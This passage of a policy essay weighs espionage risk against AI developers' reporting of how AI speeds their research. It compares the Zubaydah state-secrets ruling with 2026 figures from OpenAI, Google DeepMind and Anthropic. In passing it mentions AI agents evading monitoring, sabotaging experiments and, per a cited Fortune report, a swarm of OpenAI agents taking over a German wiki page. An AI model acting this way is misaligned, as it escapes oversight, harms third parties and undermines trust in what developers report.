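1. It is as specific as the information requested.
2. It matches the information requested, including the period covered.
3. The government released it officially, in a documented disclosure.

The congressional report covered the wrong years. The CIA's activities in a country can change even if the same regime stays in power, so confirming them for one period may reveal something new about another. Sentelle added that the trial judge should have considered possible harm, not embarrassment, and that assessing the harm was the CIA director's job. He also quoted an earlier ruling that it is one thing for a reporter to say something is so, but "quite another thing for one in a position to know of it officially."

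Judges apply the test rigidly. The D.C. Circuit (2016) called it "quite strict" and said that releasing similar information is not enough. In a case that the D.C. Circuit (2011) reviewed, a trial judge had held that the FBI could not acknowledge something on the CIA's behalf. Breyer cited this body of law to support his ruling in *Zubaydah*, though he called the comparison imperfect. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

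The three conditions are useful for comparing a leak with a report, but they determine when an agency must release something, not how much a reader would learn from it. Suppose a developer officially reports that 30 per cent of its computing power went to experiments in the spring, and everyone knows that this share rarely moves by more than three points in a quarter. The summer figure would fail the second condition, even though a rival could already estimate it at between 27 and 33 per cent. A stolen budget containing the exact summer figure would fail the third condition, but if the rival trusted the budget, a report would add nothing.

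### What carries over to a developer's report

Breyer's argument about doubt may apply better to AI research than it did to the Polish site. In the earlier example, a rival was deciding whether to let AI agents run most of its experiments. A report that settled whether the method worked was worth 30 to a rival that was 50 per cent confident in it, but would be worth only 0.6 to one that was 99 per cent confident. The evidence about Poland was strong enough to support 99 per cent confidence, while rumours about how a developer runs its research usually leave a rival closer to 50 per cent.

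A denial can be worth more to a rival than a confirmation. At 50 per cent confidence, the rival in the example would make the bet anyway, so a report that the method works wouldn't change its plans. The rival would benefit only if the developer reported that the method failed, which would save it from losing 60. At 25 per cent confidence, the rival would decline the bet, so only a report that the method works would help it.

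The CIA could avoid both confirming and denying by refusing to answer. A developer can do the same with journalists, and may gain if competitors spend money on a false rumour. A formal report removes that option for every subject on the form, because even "none" is an answer.

The majority's treatment of the contractors supports the view that reporting adds little espionage risk. If confirmation from two people who took part is equivalent to confirmation from the CIA, then a research director who moves to a competitor can confirm much of what a formal report would, at least about the period before she left.

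Most of the argument about foreign partners doesn't apply to AI reporting. A developer that reports how it divides its computing power breaks no promise to an intelligence service. It may owe confidentiality to a chip supplier or a customer, but contracts can allow disclosures that the law requires.

Trust between developers and the regulator is a closer parallel. If officials publicly confirmed one company's confidential figures, other companies might file as little as possible. They couldn't refuse to cooperate altogether, as a foreign intelligence service could, but the laws in California and New York leave them a good deal of choice about how much detail to provide.

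A confidential filing confirms nothing to the public unless it leaks. Even then, readers would have to judge whether the copy was genuine, as Soviet scientists had to do with their spies' papers, for which the Smyth Report was one possible check. The regulator could preserve that doubt by refusing to comment, but only if it refused every time. If ten purported filings appeared online, two of them real, and the regulator denied only the eight fakes, it would confirm the other two. Prosecuting someone for stealing a filing could have the same effect, because the charge would reveal that the filing exists.

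The wording of a reporting form matters too. Zubaydah's requests named Poland, so answering them would have confirmed the location. If a regulator wrote to one developer asking about "your agents that run training experiments overnight", the letter would confirm that such agents existed. If the regulator instead used a standard form to ask every developer how long its longest unsupervised experiment ran, the form would reveal nothing until a developer filled it in.

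Kagan's distinction between where something happened and what happened could help when a regulator publishes some of the answers. The regulator might describe how an AI agent evaded its monitoring without naming the company or the project. Mitchell and Jessen testified this way in an earlier lawsuit, using code names for the sites. There are so few frontier developers, though, that readers might still guess the company.

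### When any disclosure counts as harmful

Officials who accept the majority's reasoning can find a reason to withhold almost anything. Besides facts that nobody knows, they can withhold facts that have leaked, however widely, because confirming them would remove the remaining doubt. According to Courthouse News Service, one justice suggested during oral argument that the privilege might need a new name if it covered things that everybody knew.

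Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Murphy (2025), in *The Chamber of Secrets*, argues that the Court in effect announced that judges will not review the government's claims in certain situations. The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) finds that the majority avoided giving the government anything close to absolute deference. One of Zubaydah's lawyers, in the Just Security article *In US v. Husayn (Abu Zubaydah), the Supreme Court Calls Torture What It Is*, considered the ruling narrow and called it "a loss for the Biden administration poorly disguised as a win." Because the government conceded that Zubaydah's treatment was no longer classified, the lawyer expected to get the testimony eventually by asking new questions that didn't mention Poland.

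The history of the privilege gives good reason for suspicion. In *Reynolds*, the government refused to give an accident report to the widows of three men killed in a plane crash, and the Supreme Court accepted, without reading the report, that it probably mentioned secret equipment. The report, declassified about half a century later, contained nothing about the equipment but supported the widows' claim of negligence. Goitein gives another example from 1947, when the Atomic Energy Commission classified radiation experiments on people partly because disclosure might lead to lawsuits.

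AI developers have similar motives. A company may want to hide a record of AI agents sabotaging experiments because it would frighten customers, and can easily say that disclosing it would help attackers. Courts defer to the CIA partly because Congress made its director responsible for protecting intelligence sources. A company has no comparable public duty, so a regulator has less reason to take its word.

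A regulator could test an objection by requiring the developer to explain which decision a rival might change after reading the entry, and what the rival still lacks after the known leaks. If the developer can name neither, embarrassment is the more likely motive. An official should also read the disputed passage, which nobody did in *Reynolds*. This would be straightforward for published frameworks in California and New York, where developers that redact them must keep the full text.

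The harm Breyer described comes from confirming something in public, so it is not a reason for a developer to refuse to tell a regulator the same fact in confidence. A developer could still object that a spy might steal the filing, and the regulator would have to weigh that risk against its need for the information.

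## The research figures that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in 2026

Between September and December 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published figures on how AI was changing their own research. Neither California's law nor New York's required such figures, so the companies chose what to include. For several of the figures, we can compare what outsiders could have known beforehand with what the developer disclosed.

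### OpenAI's figures

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day on coding agents, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Both amounts are at the prices OpenAI charges customers, so its own costs were probably lower. OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

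OpenAI also added up the running time of its researchers' agents, including those started by other agents, and counted every eight hours as one agent-workday. There were 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday and points out that it measures running time, not output. One agent per researcher, running day and night, would produce almost the same figure. The typical researcher's agents probably ran for much less time, because spending at the 90th percentile was roughly 12 times the median.

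OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether its agents succeeded at tasks with a checkable outcome and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. This breakdown is the post's closest match to the metric Chan and colleagues proposed on AI in high-stakes decisions.

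The most exact figures concern computing power. On 7 August, early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to confine it to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. OpenAI added that the rise offset about 85 per cent of the fall, which is enough to work out how the chips were split. If Astra-class models had *A* chips and the others had *B*:

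0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Astra-class models therefore had about a quarter of the chips before the new restrictions and about a tenth a week later. A competitor could use those shares to judge how heavily OpenAI was investing in its newest model, although they cover only the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, which earlier security measures had already disrupted. A regulator that publishes only percentage changes could reveal the underlying shares in the same way.

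| Figure | How else a rival might have learned it | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Median and 90th-percentile agent spending | Recruits could describe their own teams, but not the whole company | How much computing to budget for each researcher |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Staff could say that agents ran constantly, but few would know the ratio | Probably none, because it doesn't measure output |
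| Intervention in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | By testing OpenAI's public models on its own research | How many people to assign to supervising agents |
| Very little high-level planning by agents | From a few recruits on different teams | Whether to invest in agents that choose experiments |
| Chips moved from Astra to other models | From senior staff, or engineers who manage the chips | How far to expect security restrictions to slow OpenAI down |

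A rival could have learned the general picture behind most of these entries from staff talk, but not the company-wide numbers. It may not need those numbers, since knowing that the median is $600 rather than "several hundred dollars" would hardly change its budget. The findings on intervention and planning are more useful because they concern what agents still do badly. After reading them, a rival about to let its agents work unsupervised might decide to wait.

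OpenAI published its August figures within about three weeks, so competitors learned some of these facts far sooner than they would have through leaks, which Mansfield found typically take a year or more.

### Google DeepMind's conflicting statements

OpenAI's figures mostly describe how much its researchers use agents. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on its new model, covers whether AI had made the whole research process faster, which matters more to a rival. The report found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D," but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

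Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a different impression the following month. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to help build their successors, a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu said the technique had improved quality and sped up launches, but that he didn't claim it could run without people. *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (Radar Digital, 2026) adds that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

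Both statements could be true. Google may have made a great deal of progress in the weeks between them, though that is a short time for such a change. The company may also have been answering two different questions. For example, if harder problems would have slowed progress from 100 units a year to 80, but AI tools kept it at 100, Google could correctly report no acceleration and its chief could correctly credit AI with a fifth of the progress.

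The company also had different incentives on the two occasions. A safety report that found rapid acceleration could lead to tighter safeguards or government attention, while the same claim in a newspaper interview would impress customers and investors.

A rival trying to learn from Google would have had trouble deciding what to do. The rival in the earlier example is 50 per cent confident that letting AI agents run its experiments will work, which is enough for it to go ahead. If it treats each of Google's two official statements as 80 per cent reliable evidence on the question, its confidence falls to 20 per cent after the October report, and it drops the plan. After the November interview, its confidence returns to 50 per cent, and it takes up the plan again.

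In *Zubaydah*, Justice Breyer assumed that official confirmation removes nearly all doubt. That assumption holds for a fact the speaker is sure of, such as where the CIA held a prisoner. But Google may not know how fast its research would have gone without AI, because it can't repeat the same year without it. A legal duty to be truthful would stop a developer from lying about its estimate, but the estimate could still be wrong.

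A competitor that hired someone from Google DeepMind could learn which tasks the recruit's team had automated, and any competitor could see that Gemini releases had sped up. But it couldn't tell from either fact how much of the improvement came from AI rather than from extra chips. Little about that had probably leaked already, and Google's report reduced the remaining uncertainty less than one might expect.

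### Anthropic's productivity estimate

Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic reported its staff were on average four times as productive when they used Mythos Preview, the model it withheld from the public because of its cyber capabilities.

A fourfold gain for staff may speed up research by less than a factor of four. If the gain applies only to tasks that take up half of a researcher's week, those tasks shrink to an eighth of a week, and she finishes all her work in 62.5 per cent of the time, or 1.6 times as fast. Her experiments may also have to wait for chips. When Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, discussed Anthropic's claims on its blog, one reader commented that Anthropic had "a lot to clarify" and another was surprised that it had published any estimate.

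IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, faster trend in capabilities, but that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. Faster research should eventually produce models that improve faster, so a rival with access only to public benchmarks had reason to doubt that Anthropic's research had sped up much.

A competitor couldn't repeat the measurement either, because it couldn't give Mythos Preview to its own researchers. It could have asked former Anthropic employees, but they could have described only their own experience. If the competitor believed the number, it might give its researchers its largest model before release, even if that model was too expensive or too dangerous to sell. But an estimate with so many possible meanings is weak support for an expensive decision, and the competitor would learn more from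 an account of which tasks had sped up.

Anthropic has since proposed more systematic measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power, and the paper gives a snapshot of each from inside the company. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor figures like these. If the evaluators confirmed the figures publicly, rivals would have more reason to rely on them too.

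### Outside estimates of Anthropic's training runs

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates of Anthropic's training computation had typically been too high.

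Epoch AI, an outside research group, uses such estimates to calculate how much AI progress comes from better software. It compares models' capabilities with the computing power used to train them. Suppose a new model matches what older methods could have achieved with 6 × 10²⁶ operations. An analyst who thinks the developer used 3 × 10²⁶ would conclude that its methods were twice as efficient as the older ones. If the developer really used 10²⁶, its methods were six times as efficient.

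The correction could matter a good deal to a rival with few chips. Suppose it has 30,000, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves during training. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a little over three months. If the rival believed it needed five times as many operations, it would expect the run to take about 16 months and might give up on matching the model.

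Kaplan didn't say which methods made the models so efficient, so a rival would still have to find or steal them. But his statement is useful to a spy because it suggests that Anthropic's algorithmic insights are worth more than outsiders had thought. A strategic fact like this can increase the risk of espionage even if nobody can build anything from it.

The disclosure is also imprecise, since it covers only "most" models and "fewer than 10²⁶" could mean slightly fewer or far fewer. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. A rival interested in those models would have learned little about how much computing went into training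 them.

Kaplan's correction is good evidence that informed outsiders can be wrong about a basic fact until the company speaks. But we can see errors only from outsiders who publish their estimates. OpenAI or a Chinese developer might have had a better figure from a former Anthropic engineer and kept it private. Anthropic seems to lose relatively few people to OpenAI, though, judging by SignalFire's 2025 figures, so its competitors may not have had a good source.

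Public estimates can also mislead regulators. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models may fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in both state laws, although a single model above it would give Anthropic the duties of a large developer. A legislator who relied on public estimates would have expected the laws to cover more Claude models than they do.

### Training data that only the developers could measure

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who on 22 November had published OpenAI's *pretraining loss*. This is the average penalty a model receives for failing to predict the next word of a text, calculated the same way as the penalty used in distillation. Developers measure it after a model's main training run and before reinforcement learning. Customers can't measure it because they use the model only after reinforcement learning.

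Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) soon analysed Pachocki's data on 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by the evaluation organisation METR. They found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A rival that had concentrated on reinforcement learning might respond to this finding by moving chips back to pretraining.

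Anthropic published its own curve 12 days after OpenAI. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), appeared within hours, at 6:35 the next morning in Beijing. It highlighted three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, at the end of Anthropic's charts. The November model had scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Anthropic had voluntarily given competitors the kind of advance notice that Charnock and colleagues feared required disclosures would give them.

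The curves are less useful for comparing the two companies. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. If a regulator required a common test, competitors could see which company had the better base model, which neither company's release revealed.

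### What voluntary publication says about a reporting law

OpenAI wrote that "we and other companies should be required to publicly track our progress" towards recursive self-improvement, and that it would continue to publish without a legal requirement. It also said it would balance transparency against protecting security and proprietary information. A company can decide on that balance itself while publication is voluntary, but under a reporting law the legislature or the regulator would decide at least part of it.

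If a law required OpenAI to file the same August figures again, the filing would expose almost nothing new, because rivals can already read them. Quarterly reports would expose more. Rivals know that the ratio of agent time to human time was 3.1 in August, but without those reports they would have to guess whether it had reached 4 or 10 by December. Required figures might also be more exact than voluntary ones. "Over half" of tasks could become 54 per cent or 91 per cent, and a rival might make very different decisions about supervision depending on which it was.

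The published figures aren't a random sample, so they are a poor guide to how much harm leaking the withheld ones would do. Suppose a developer holds ten facts. If its rivals learned them, the first would do it 1 unit of harm, the second 2, and so on up to 10. Publishing any one of them earns it 3.5 units of goodwill. It will publish the first three, which do an average of 2 units of harm, and withhold the other seven, which would do an average of 7. A regulator that judged the withheld facts by the published ones would underestimate the harm by a factor of 3.5.

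Companies also choose which figures to publish for reasons that have little to do with espionage. OpenAI reused the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay encouraging businesses to find more work for AI, so the figure served as advertising as well as public information. Companies can also withhold facts because they are embarrassing. Fortune (2026) reported that, shortly before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence had emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. Disclosing some of what companies withhold would therefore probably not harm them competitively, but a regulator can't tell how much of it is harmless without asking about specific facts.

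OpenAI's support for a legal requirement doesn't prove that it considers the figures worthless to rivals either, because a public reporting law would give OpenAI the same information about Anthropic and Google. The steel mills von Hippel studied traded know-how in much the same way. Anthropic's quick reply to Pachocki suggests that developers can make such exchanges without a law. But a Chinese developer outside the law's reach could read every American report and publish nothing about itself, so an exchange that is fair to the American companies could still help the rivals that most worry the US government.
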